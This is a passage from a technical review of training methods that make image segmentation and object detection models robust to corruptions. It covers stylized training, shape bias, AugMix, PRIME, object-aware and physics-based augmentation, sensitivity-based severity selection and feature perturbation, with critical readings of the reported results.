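AdaIN normally applies one style to the whole image, so texture still changes where one object ends and another begins. Hamscher and colleagues instead scatter $n$ random points over the image and assign every pixel to its nearest point, which divides the image into irregular regions called Voronoi cells. With probability $p$, they apply a separate painting's style to each cell. The cell borders cut across cars and pavements, so an abrupt change of texture no longer marks the edge of an object.

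Hamscher and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-50 and SegFormer-B1 only on stylized copies of Cityscapes, not on the original images. Their robustness score, which they calculate in much the same way as rPC, rose from 27.1 to 53.9 for DeepLabv3+ with 16 cells, and from 32.5 to 57.8 for SegFormer with four cells.

As with rPC, part of the rise in the robustness score comes from lower clean scores. Multiplying the robustness score by the clean mIoU gives a mean that rises from about 20 to 34 for DeepLabv3+ and from about 22 to 34 for SegFormer. These gains of 70% and 52% are still large, but smaller than the 99% and 78% gains in the robustness score.

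Hamscher and colleagues reduced the contrast, added uniform noise, removed fine or coarse detail with filters, and scrambled the phases of the wave patterns that make up an image. These are not the corruptions used in Cityscapes-C, so the resulting scores can't be compared with an rPC from any other paper.

Full stylization costs a lot on clean images, as the table shows. Hamscher and colleagues tested partial stylization only on DeepLabv3+.

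| Training images | DeepLabv3+, clean mIoU | SegFormer-B1, clean mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Original Cityscapes | 74.4 | 67.8 |
| One style for the whole image | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| 4 cells, all stylized | 63.1 | 58.1 |
| 16 cells, all stylized | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| 16 cells, about 75% stylized | 66.2 | – |
| 16 cells, about 50% stylized | 71.1 | – |
| 16 cells, about 25% stylized | 71.9 | – |

Stylizing half the cells lowers the score on clean images by about three points, compared with 11 for full stylization, and the robustness score remains closer to that of full stylization than to the baseline. Stylizing a quarter looks slightly better, but the clean scores in that setting vary by about three points between training runs, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is better.

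The benefit of partial stylization depends on the corruption. Under uniform noise, every share of stylized cells worked about as well as full stylization. Under blur, training on partly stylized images barely changed DeepLabv3+'s performance.

Training on stylized images lowers scores on clean images mostly for rare classes. With 16 fully stylized cells, DeepLabv3+ loses only about one point on roads and two on cars, but 18 on traffic lights, 26 on buses and on motorcycles, and 30 on trains. Mean scores can hide these losses, which matter because a driving system needs to recognize traffic lights.

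All these models started from random weights, which keeps texture bias learned on ImageNet out of the comparison but is less like normal practice. SegFormer-B1 reached only 67.8 on clean images, whereas the smaller SegFormer-B0 reaches 76.2 with pretrained weights. A pretrained model is more robust to begin with, so it may gain less from training on stylized images.

With a single style per image, the convolutional DeepLabv3+ was barely more robust than the baseline. This conflicts with the detection experiments, where the same treatment raised the rPC of Faster R-CNN, also convolutional, from 33% to 51% on the detection version of Cityscapes-C. The two experiments differ in task, starting weights and corruptions, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

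### Does shape bias explain the gains?

Geirhos and colleagues introduced stylized training to increase shape bias, a model's tendency to rely on outlines rather than surface texture. Corruptions such as noise destroy texture more easily than outlines, so a model that relies on shape should withstand them better. If this explanation is right, any method that increases shape bias should help. Stylized training may instead help because the images are noisy, or because the variety of styles is useful regardless of its effect on shape bias.

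Testing the first account requires a way to measure shape bias. The usual test for classifiers uses cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and counts how often the network names the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Recent work questions this test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images includes colour and parts of the texture object's outline, so a model may be relying on shape when it gives an answer that counts as texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more examples in which the texture object's contours remain visible.

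Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, avoid style transfer and provide a measure that also works for segmentation. They make one version of each test image in which a diffusion process smooths away texture but stops at edges. In a second version, they fill Voronoi cells with random pieces of the same image, which keeps texture and destroys shape. If $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are a model's scores on the two versions, and $s$ and $t$ are the averages of those scores over many models, the shape bias is

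$$S_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s+Q_T/t}$$

A value above 0.5 means the model relies more on shape than the average model does. Heinert and colleagues tested more than 60 networks and found that those with a higher shape bias are not necessarily more robust to corruption.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, varying shape and style separately. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one type of altered image and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. For some networks, the altered images were edge maps, line drawings that a separate network extracts from the photographs. All the classifiers reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The middle columns show answer counts on 100 cue-conflict images.

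| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Mean accuracy under 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raises a network's shape bias more than training on stylized photographs does, but it leaves the network slightly less robust than one trained without altered images. Of the networks trained on altered images, the most robust one gives the fewest shape-based answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variation in style produces the robustness and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with other architectures, including ResNet-50.

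Hamscher and colleagues report that shape bias correlates with robustness among stylized segmentation models, but their convolutional model is a good counterexample. A single style per image raised its shape bias from 0.48 to 0.77, almost as far as 16 styles did (0.79). Yet its robustness score roughly doubled with 16 styles and hardly changed with one. Training on texture-free diffused images raised the shape bias further, to about 0.85, but improved robustness only slightly. That last comparison is a little unfair, because the bias test uses the same kind of diffused image.

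When Kamann and colleagues applied AdaIN to Cityscapes, the results looked noisy to them, and they suspected that training on such images works partly as training on corrupted ones. They designed Painting-by-Numbers to contain no added corruption, but its largest gains were still under noise, so a model can become robust to noise without training on noisy images. The single-style result also counts against noise as the full explanation, because the same decoder produced those images and they should contain the same artefacts.

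However, Painting-by-Numbers training images do resemble some of the test corruptions. Within a patch of flat colour, the only texture left comes from the photograph, at 1% to 30% of its normal contrast for the ResNet-50 model. Half the training images are therefore extreme examples of reduced contrast. This could explain much of the improvement under the contrast corruption, and perhaps under fog, without any change in how the model uses shape.

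Kamann and colleagues tested whether their ResNet-50 model uses shape by altering one class at a time in otherwise clean test images and measuring the share of that class's pixels the model still found. When they replaced the texture of cars with a flat average colour, the ordinary model found 24.5% of the car pixels and the model trained on painted images found 78.6%. For pavements, the ordinary model found 21.1% and the other 53.8%. The ordinary model did better on buildings, which have no distinctive outline, finding 88.9% against 51.2%. When they added severe noise to the cars alone, the ordinary model found less than 5% of the car pixels and the model trained on painted images found 40% to 50%.

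This is good evidence that the painted model can recognise a car by its outline, though flat patches of colour also closely resemble its training images. It isn't evidence that this ability makes the model robust to corruption. The noise test can't show this either, since a model that was robust to noise for any other reason would also pass.

For convolutional networks, the evidence favours variety of appearance as the explanation. It fits both Mummadi and colleagues' edge-map results and the gain from using 16 styles instead of one. Mummadi and colleagues also found that transferring styles between ordinary ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings. The explanation is less clear for transformers, because in Hamscher and colleagues' tests SegFormer was most robust with one or four styles and less robust with more.

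Mummadi and colleagues also found signs that an ordinary network already contains robust features but makes little use of them. They froze the convolutions of a normally trained classifier and retrained only the scale and shift parameters in its normalization layers, using images with Gaussian blur. Accuracy under that blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. If ordinary networks do contain such features, stylization may work less by teaching new ones than by changing which ones the network relies on.

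### How much to stylize, and for which model

The stylized images should supplement the originals. Combined training, half-painted batches and partly stylized cells all keep real texture in the training data and reduce accuracy on clean images far less than replacing all the originals does.

The right amount of stylization depends on how much the task relies on texture. In street scenes, where objects have stable outlines and predictable positions, stylization reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly. The loss is larger on PASCAL Context, a set of varied photographs with 33 classes. Training with one style per image lowered the clean-image score of Hamscher and colleagues' DeepLabv3+ from 52.3 to 39.9 mIoU. Bicycles lost only two points, but sheep lost 22, presumably because a sheep without its woolly texture looks much like other animals. COCO also contains many animals, which may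 be why stylization reduces accuracy more there than on Cityscapes.

Training on stylized images can also improve a classifier's accuracy on clean images. Siedel and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, and stylized only some of them. Accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.9% on clean images and from 48.8% to 62.3% on corrupted ones. As in segmentation, the best robustness generally required stylizing a larger share of the images than the best clean accuracy did. Detectors and segmentation models also become more robust, but they mostly do not gain accuracy on clean images.

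The best pattern of stylization seems to depend on the architecture. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation*, Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) used Voronoi stylization with pretrained models, training them on computer-generated images and testing them on real near-infrared images taken inside cars and on streets. This tests robustness to a change of image source rather than to corruption, but it adds evidence about pretrained models, which experiments that trained from scratch did not cover.

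For car interiors, using one style per image lowered DeepLabv3+'s score from 32.0 to 29.7. A separate step that makes the synthetic images look infrared raised it to 35.2, and combining that step with 16 cells, a quarter of them stylized, raised it to 44.3. Mask2Former, with a large Swin backbone, did best with one style for the whole image, which raised its score from 56.8 to 62.0 indoors and from 59.0 to 61.9 on streets. SegFormer-B5 is also a transformer but scored highest with 16 cells, so using one style for transformers is only a starting point for tuning. The two Voronoi studies share several researchers, and no independent group has confirmed the pattern in these results.

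Computing time is rarely the deciding factor if the images are stylized before training. On an older graphics card, Hamscher and colleagues needed 0.16 seconds per image for one style and 4.1 seconds for 16 cells. At those rates, stylizing the 2,975 Cityscapes training images takes about eight minutes or 3.4 hours. Stylizing images afresh during training gives more variety but is slower. In Siedel and colleagues' tests, doing so together with another augmentation made each pass through the data take about 2.7 times as long.

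For segmentation with a convolutional backbone, Painting-by-Numbers is the easiest method to try first because it needs only the existing labels. Datasets with only bounding boxes have no label maps to paint, so detectors usually need AdaIN. Painting-by-Numbers made all five backbones worse on JPEG images, so it is worth testing on such images before adopting it for a camera that sends compressed video.

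## Adding corruptions and mixed augmentations during fine-tuning

Stylization prepares a model for corruption indirectly, by making texture less reliable during training. The direct method is to corrupt the training images. The training code can apply noise, blur and colour changes as it loads each image, and the labels stay valid. This works well against corruptions like those in training, but there is little evidence that it helps against others. AugMix and PRIME offer more variety, but they must be adapted for boxes and masks.

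### Training on noise and blur

In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) trained a small network to segment camouflaged objects, such as insects on bark. Each training image was paired with a copy that had one of eight corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. With the corrupted copies, the network's Dice coefficient, an overlap measure from 0 to 1, was 0.685 on clean images and 0.632 on corrupted ones. Without them, it was 0.683 and 0.591. Training on the copies therefore recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to corruption, without reducing accuracy on clean images.

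The test used the same eight corruptions as the training, so the gain may not extend to others. Only severity level 5 was new, since training stopped at level 4. Under motion blur, the network's score fell from 0.590 at level 4 to 0.562 at level 5. The score of SINet-v2, a larger model that Sayem tested with its published weights, fell from 0.483 to 0.439. SINet-v2 still had the higher average over all corruptions (0.644), because it started from 0.734 on clean images.

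Wu (2026), in *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors*, added random blur and noise when training a detector that combines colour and infrared images from drones. The simplest version's score on clean images rose from 75.5 to 79.5 AP50, and the share of its clean score that it kept under six kinds of degradation rose from 87.9% to 92.0%. Two stronger versions gained only about half a point on clean images, so the four-point gain is probably due more to a weak starting model than to the augmentation.

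### Corruptions that were not in training

Research on classifiers gives reasons to doubt that the benefit spreads. Besides the early result by Geirhos and colleagues, *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Clements and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Eric Mintun and colleagues that links the kind of robustness an augmentation provides to what the augmentation looks like. *PhysAug* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that models trained with visual transformations can remain vulnerable to noise in particular frequency bands (patterns of a certain fineness).

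Augmentation also helps detectors against some corruptions much more than others. In *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes with photometric distortion, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour. The score rose from 32.0 to 39.1 under the brightness corruption and from 29.8 to 36.0 in simulated fog. It barely changed under defocus blur (17.2 to 17.9), and under Gaussian noise it rose only from 0.5 to 1.6, so the detector still failed almost completely.

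Wu's results suggest that augmentation also gives some benefit against degradations unlike those used in training. Of the six test degradations, only blur and noise resembled the training augmentation. The others were low light, a missing infrared image and two degrees of misalignment between the cameras. Wu does not report the augmented detectors' results for each degradation, but the averages allow a rough check. Before augmentation, the simplest detector kept 90.1% of its score under blur and 88.5% under noise. If both had risen to 100% with the other four unchanged, the average over all six would have been 91.5%, but the actual average was 92.0%. For Wu's full model, the same calculation gives at most 96.5%, and the actual average was 97.1%. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from the other four degradations, though the margins are about the size of the variation between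 training runs.

Real weather is a harder test for segmentation models. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Cityscapes with an augmentation from Hendrycks and Dietterich, which they describe as colour jitter or noise, then tested them on ACDC and measured mIoU. One of the models, HRNet, is a convolutional network that keeps a fine feature grid throughout.

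| Model and training | Cityscapes, clean | Rain | Fog | Snow | Night | ACDC mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, ordinary | 67.9 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 47.0 |
| SegFormer, corruptions added | 67.4 | 54.0 | 64.7 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 49.2 |
| HRNet, ordinary | 70.5 | 44.2 | 58.7 | 44.2 | 18.9 | 41.5 |
| HRNet, corruptions added | 69.3 | 50.8 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 22.8 | 43.2 |

Both models gain about two points on average in real weather and lose about one point or less on clean images. However, HRNet loses almost six points in snow. Yin and colleagues took the baseline scores from another paper, so part of each difference may come from the training set-up.

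### Keeping labels and objects together

Some operations in AugMix and PRIME move the contents of the image, so the labels must move too. For segmentation, applying the same rotation or shear to the label mask keeps it correct apart from rounding at the edges.

Boxes are less convenient. Suppose a round road sign exactly fills a square box. If the augmentation rotates the image by 10 degrees, the tightest upright box stays the same size. A common shortcut is to rotate the four corners of the old box and draw an upright box around them, which produces a label 16% wider and taller than the sign. Its IoU with the tight box is about 0.745, so a detector that learned to reproduce such labels would fail half of the ten IoU thresholds used to compute AP.

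AugMix blends several warped copies of an image, so no single box or mask fits the result. Lee and colleagues found that AugMix lowered their detector's AP on clean images by 2.7 points, which they attribute to these unclear object locations.

Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Yamada and Otani remove the geometric operations from PRIME and keep its random filters and colour changes. Zheng and colleagues apply one operation at a time, then crop the result to remove the empty borders that a rotation leaves. Lee and colleagues confine spatial changes to the inside of each object's box. In *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix*, Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues (2021) exchange superpixels, small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, between images instead of blending them, so the seams follow object boundaries.

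AugMix itself gives inconsistent results for segmentation. Zheng and colleagues found that PSPNet and SegFormer scored about three points lower on clean Cityscapes images with AugMix than with the standard training recipe. Yin and colleagues used AugMix to train Mask2Former on PASCAL VOC and tested it on photographs edited with an image-generating diffusion model. AugMix raised the score from 87.5 to 91.6 mIoU on the unedited reconstructions and from 85.3 to 87.0 when the weather was changed, but lowered it from 61.5 to 56.8 when the material of objects was changed.

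AugMix barely changed the model's mean score over the four kinds of edit (77.8 before, 77.5 after). The share of its score that the model kept on edited images fell from 0.89 to 0.84, mainly because its score on unedited images rose. Yin and colleagues exaggerate the problem when they conclude from this fall that AugMix fails to improve robustness to changes of appearance.

### Matching predictions between two copies

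AugMix's consistency loss, which penalises differing predictions, needs adapting as well. Lee and colleagues use a version that compares an image with one augmented copy. If $p$ is the predicted distribution over classes for the original and $p_+$ the one for the augmented copy, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cs}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_+\,\|\,M]\big),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+p_+)$$

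KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. The loss is zero when the two predictions agree.

A segmentation model makes a pair of predictions for each pixel, one on the original image and one on the augmented copy, and comparing them makes sense only if the pixel shows the same thing in both. A detector has to compare the same region in both images. A region from the original can also be used for the copy unless the augmentation moves objects, in which case the training code must map one set of predictions onto the other before comparing them.

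Forcing agreement everywhere can also be counterproductive, since the clean prediction may itself be wrong. Sayem's network therefore predicts its own error $u$ at every pixel, between 0 and 1, and gives less weight to pixels where it expects to be wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\big\|(p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupt}})\odot(1-u)\big\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the two maps. Without this loss and the error prediction, the score on corrupted images fell from 0.632 to 0.619. Removing the corrupted images changed the score much more, but this comparison slightly overstates their effect because removing them also leaves the consistency loss with nothing to compare.

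### PRIME during fine-tuning

Yamada and Otani chose to test PRIME on dense prediction because it doesn't require changing the loss. They fine-tuned their PRIME-pretrained ResNet-50 on COCO and ADE20K, with and without PRIME, and measured AP for COCO and mIoU for ADE20K.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Drop (1 − rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Ordinary | 36.4 | 28.3 | 22.3% |
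| COCO | With PRIME | 31.5 | 24.8 | 21.2% |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 40.6 | 28.6 | 29.7% |
| ADE20K | With PRIME | 40.9 | 30.6 | 25.3% |

On ADE20K, PRIME raises the corrupted score by two points without lowering the clean score. On COCO, it lowers the clean score by five points and the corrupted score by 3.5, so the percentage drop from clean to corrupted images shrinks slightly even though the detector is worse on both. Yamada and Otani compared several other sets of starting weights, including an ordinary Swin-T, and saw the same loss of clean accuracy on COCO and no significant effect on ADE20K.

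They did not test why the tasks differ. They kept the strengths that PRIME's designers had chosen for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture. A random filter that leaves a large dog recognisable may erase a distant pedestrian, yet the box label stays, so the detector has to learn to find something no longer visible. ADE20K labels every pixel, and large regions such as walls and sky, which a filter is less likely to erase, fill much of each picture. This would explain the difference, but so might dataset size. ADE20K has about 20,000 training images and COCO several times as many, so ADE20K has more to gain from added variety.

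Yamada and Otani also left out PRIME's consistency loss and suggest that including it, with more careful tuning, might help. The missing loss can't be the whole explanation, because they left it out in both tasks. The COCO result is therefore stronger evidence against copying a classifier's settings into a detector than against PRIME itself.

### Object-aware augmentation

Lee and colleagues designed OA-Mix, an image augmentation that accounts for where the objects are. Their full method, OA-DG, combines it with additional loss terms called OA-Loss.

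OA-Mix divides a training image into the labelled objects, the background and some random rectangles, and applies a different random operation to each. One car may become darker while the road behind it changes colour. It then blends every region $P$ with the original:

$$I_{\text{mix}}=\sum_{P}\big(m\,I_{\text{aug}}^{P}+(1-m)\,I_{\text{orig}}^{P}\big)$$

OA-Mix draws the weight $m$ at random from a distribution that depends on how clearly the object stands out. It measures this by averaging a saliency map over the object, where the map marks the parts of an image whose frequency content is hard to predict. A grey car on a grey road has low average saliency, so OA-Mix keeps more of the original there to avoid erasing the few details that identify the car.

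OA-Loss combines the consistency loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the feature vectors of objects in the same class, such as two cars, and pushes apart those of different classes, such as a car and a person. OA-Loss treats background regions separately because one may contain half a bicycle and another only sky. It pulls each background region only towards its own augmented copy and pushes it away from all the others.

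The table shows Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 on the detection version of Cityscapes-C.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | JPEG | mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 29.8 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Photometric distortion | 42.7 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 36.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 31.2 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 37.3 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
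| OA-DG (OA-Mix and OA-Loss) | 43.4 | 8.2 | 24.6 | 38.4 | 22.0 | 21.8 |

OA-DG raises mPC by 6.4 points and the clean score by 1.2. Most of the mPC gain comes from the augmented images, since OA-Loss adds only one point. On average, the detector still keeps only half its clean score under corruption, up from 36%, and it performs very poorly on noisy images. On YOLOv3, the method adds 2.6 points on clean images and 3.2 under corruption.

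In an ablation, region-by-region operations without blending lowered the clean score to 40.5 and gave an mPC of 17.5. Blending every region with the original in the same way raised these to 41.6 and 19.7, and adjusting the blend to each object raised them to 42.7 and 20.8. Blending with the original therefore improved robustness more than adjusting the blend to each object did, but only the object-aware version beat standard training on clean images.

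Lee and colleagues also report that OA-Mix is far better than stylized training, for which they give a clean score of 36.3 and an mPC of 17.2. Michaelis and colleagues published the same scores for combined training. That training raised mPC by 5.0 points over their own baseline, which is close to OA-Mix's gain of 5.4. Stylized training's apparent loss of six points on clean images probably comes from comparing two different training set-ups.

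### PhysAug and results in bad weather

Xu and colleagues base their augmentation, PhysAug, on how light reaches a camera through the atmosphere. Particles in the air scatter light across the whole scene, block it in some places and add a haze of their own. PhysAug imitates this with

$$\text{PhysAug}(x)=Q\cdot\big(\hat{h}_g(x)+\hat{h}_o(x)\big)+\Lambda$$

Here $\hat{h}_g$ passes the image through a random 3 by 3 filter to imitate uneven lighting. The term $\hat{h}_o$ adds random wave patterns, each multiplied by a random value at every pixel, to imitate dust and droplets. The constant $Q$ is the strength of the incoming light, which Xu and colleagues set to 1. The term $\Lambda$ adds a random amount of haze. None of this moves the objects, so their bounding boxes stay valid. The detector and its loss don't change.

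On the detection version of Cityscapes-C, Xu and colleagues report a gain of 7.2 points over the baseline, slightly more than OA-DG's 6.4. The physical explanation may not account for all of the gain. Waves multiplied by random pixel values could resemble sensor noise as much as dust, and an ordinary detector has the most room to improve on noisy images.

Both groups also trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 on sunny daytime driving scenes and tested it on the Diverse Weather Dataset. Part of that dataset comes from Foggy Cityscapes, which uses simulated fog. DivAlign, by Danish and colleagues, combines varied augmentation with a loss that aligns the detector's predictions.

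| Training | Day, sunny | Night, clear | Dusk, rain | Night, rain | Day, fog | Mean of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Lee and colleagues) | 48.1 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 32.0 | 26.2 |
| Baseline (Xu and colleagues) | 50.4 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| OA-DG | 55.8 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| DivAlign | 52.8 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 24.1 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| PhysAug | 60.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 23.1 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

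Xu and colleagues report a mean of 30.2 for their baseline, but the four scores beside it average 28.6, so the gain from PhysAug is 8.9 points rather than the reported 7.3. PhysAug also raises the sunny-day score by 9.8 points, so much of the improvement in bad weather comes from a detector that is better in all conditions. Such a large gain on familiar images suggests that the baseline was overfitting. Even with PhysAug, the score on rainy nights is less than 40% of the score on sunny days.

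Aligning predictions seems to help DivAlign more than it helped OA-DG. DivAlign's augmentation alone averages 33.5 in the four harder conditions, and its alignment loss adds two points. In OA-DG, OA-Loss adds only half a point to OA-Mix and lowers the sunny-day score from 56.4 to 55.8.

Since then, research has moved to stronger backbones. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) introduces Cauvis, a detector based on DINOv2. It beats OA-DG under all fifteen corruptions on Cityscapes-C, by 13.8 points of mPC on average, but it beats an ordinary Faster R-CNN with DINOv2 by only 6.3 points. The backbone alone therefore beats OA-DG by about 7.5 points, which is more than OA-DG gained over standard training.

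*GIFT* (2026) also uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone as its baseline. It labels the OA-DG scores on Cityscapes-C as AP50, a label that Lee and colleagues don't use, so comparing scores across these papers requires care. None of these comparisons settles whether OA-Mix or PhysAug still helps when the detector has a DINOv2 backbone.

### Choosing severities by sensitivity

An augmentation should be strong enough for the model to learn much from it, but not so strong that the training images become unreadable. Zheng and colleagues measure the strength at which a segmentation model begins to fail and concentrate the training there.

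They use 24 basic operations. Twelve make one of six colour channels lighter or darker, ten rotate, shear or shift the image in either direction, and the last two are Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. For each operation, the method tries several strengths $\alpha$ up to a maximum $\alpha_L$. At each strength, it measures the model's score on the altered images, $\mathrm{MA}(\alpha)$, which is their mIoU. It also measures how much the images have changed, using the kernel inception distance, $\mathrm{KID}(\alpha)$. This is the distance between the features that a separate pretrained network computes for the clean and the altered images. The two combine into one curve:

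$$g(\alpha)=\frac{\mathrm{MA}(0)-\mathrm{MA}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{MA}(0)-\mathrm{MA}(\alpha_L)}-\frac{\mathrm{KID}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{KID}(\alpha_L)}+\frac{2\alpha}{\alpha_L}$$

The first term is the share of the total accuracy loss reached at strength $\alpha$, and the second is the share of the total change in the images. The third rises steadily and keeps the levels from bunching up completely. $g$ runs from 0 to 2, and the method picks the five strengths at which it equals 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Where accuracy falls faster than the images change, the curve is steep and the chosen levels lie close together. For Gaussian noise in one example, the levels were 6.4, 12.4, 17.7, 26.9 and 50, so most fell in the lower half of the range.

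Measuring the whole curve would take too long during training, so the method estimates it. It starts with a straight line from 0 to 2, measures the true value at the level where the estimate is most uncertain, redraws the curve through that point, and repeats these steps until the remaining uncertainty is small. The method runs this whole procedure four times during training.

Each training image then receives one operation or, with a probability of 1 in 25, none. Within an operation, the probability of level $i$ depends on how well the model copes with it:

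$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{MA}_i^2}{\sum_{j}\mathrm{MA}_j^2}$$

If a model scored 0.68, 0.62, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15 at the five levels, the mildest would appear 35% of the time and the harshest 2%. Zheng and colleagues justify favoring mild levels by citing Kamann and Rother's finding that robustness in segmentation mostly rises with clean accuracy. This argument is weak because the finding comes from comparing different architectures, which provides little evidence about how strong an augmentation should be.

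### What the sensitivity analysis adds

Zheng and colleagues compare their method with the best training recipe released by each model's maintainers and with several general-purpose augmentations. One of these is AutoAugment, which applies operations that an automated search selected in advance. All scores in the table are mIoU for models trained on Cityscapes. The corrupted images were made with the ImageNet-C algorithms.

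| Training | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, corrupted | PSPNet, ACDC | SegFormer, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 35.7 | 24.9 | 14.6 | 48.4 |
| AugMix | 66.7 | – | 22.2 | 73.4 |
| AutoAugment | 69.6 | – | 26.9 | 73.8 |
| Standard recipe | 69.9 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 76.3 |
| Sensitivity-informed | 71.8 | 32.6 | 26.3 | 76.3 |
| Same, without sensitivity analysis | 69.7 | 31.4 | 27.1 | – |

PSPNet scores 2.0 points higher on clean images and 1.1 points higher on corrupted ones than it does with the standard recipe. It keeps 45% of its clean score either way, so the gain on corrupted images is about proportional to the gain on clean ones. On images altered with the 24 training operations, its score rises much more, from 52.1 to 58.4. This is direct evidence from segmentation that robustness to changes seen in training extends only weakly to others, even though the training included noise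 and blur. SegFormer's clean score barely changes.

The paper emphasises much larger improvements, such as a doubling of PSPNet's clean score, but it measures them against the model trained without augmentation, which is unusually weak. That model scored 35.7 on clean images, less than half the 78.8 that Kamann and Rother's PSPNet scored on clean Cityscapes. It also scored higher on altered images (44.5) than on clean ones, which makes little sense unless something went wrong in its training or testing. The model trained with the standard recipe is therefore the only useful baseline.

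The ACDC results require another correction, because the paper's tables disagree about which column is mIoU and which is mean class accuracy. The definitions settle the matter. For any class,

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\;\le\;\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The left side is the class's IoU and the right side is its accuracy, so mIoU can never exceed mean class accuracy, and the column with the lower numbers must be mIoU. On that reading, the full method scores 26.3 in real bad weather, slightly below AutoAugment (26.9) and the same method without sensitivity analysis (27.1). It beats the standard recipe by one or two points in fog and rain and ties with it in snow. At night it scores 9.2, compared with 15.5 for AutoAugment. Zheng and colleagues suggest that darkening, which would help most at night, is applied too rarely because every operation has the same probability.

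Geometric operations contribute more than colour changes. Without geometric operations, PSPNet's clean score falls to 42.4 and its corrupted score to 23.4. Without colour changes, the scores are 70.2 and 31.4, close to those of the standard recipe. This is consistent with the weakness of the model without augmentation, and suggests that much of the benefit comes from ordinary variety in position and angle, which has little to do with corruption.

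The method helped most on Synapse, a small set of abdominal CT scans, where it raised the clean score from 65.1 to 70.4 and the corrupted score from 31.0 to 37.1. On ADE20K both scores stayed within 0.3 points of the standard recipe, and on PASCAL VOC both fell slightly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that large, varied datasets already contain much of the variation that augmentation would add. If so, measuring sensitivity is most worth the extra work for specialised datasets with few labelled images, and least worth it for a street-scene model that already starts from a strong backbone.

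## Perturbing features and using adversarial examples

Augmenting images takes computing time, and the builder has to choose the operations and their strengths. Perturbing the features inside the network during training avoids most of this work. It takes a few arithmetic operations on feature grids that the network has already computed, and it needs no list of corruptions. Boxes and masks stay valid if every position in a grid receives the same change. However, nobody can tell by looking at a perturbed feature grid which corruption it resembles, so the builder has to test the model to find out what it has learned to withstand.

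### Channel-wise feature augmentation

Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers*, introduced channel-wise feature augmentation (CWFA) for models such as SegFormer. They reason that a corruption such as noise affects the whole image, so it should shift all the features in a channel in a similar way, wherever they lie. CWFA imitates such a shift. After a stage of the backbone, it averages each channel $c$ over the $H \times W$ positions of the feature grid $X$. It then rescales the vector of averages to a fixed length $\epsilon$ and adds the result at every position:

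$$\bar{x}_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j,m}X_{c,j,m},\qquad \hat{X}_{c,j,m}=X_{c,j,m}+\epsilon\,\frac{\bar{x}_c}{\|\bar{x}\|_2}$$

Suppose a grid has two channels with averages 3 and 4, so the vector of averages has length 5. With $\epsilon=9$, CWFA adds 5.4 to the first channel and 7.2 to the second at every position. The averages become 8.4 and 11.2, a vector with the same direction but a length of 14. Differences between positions stay the same.

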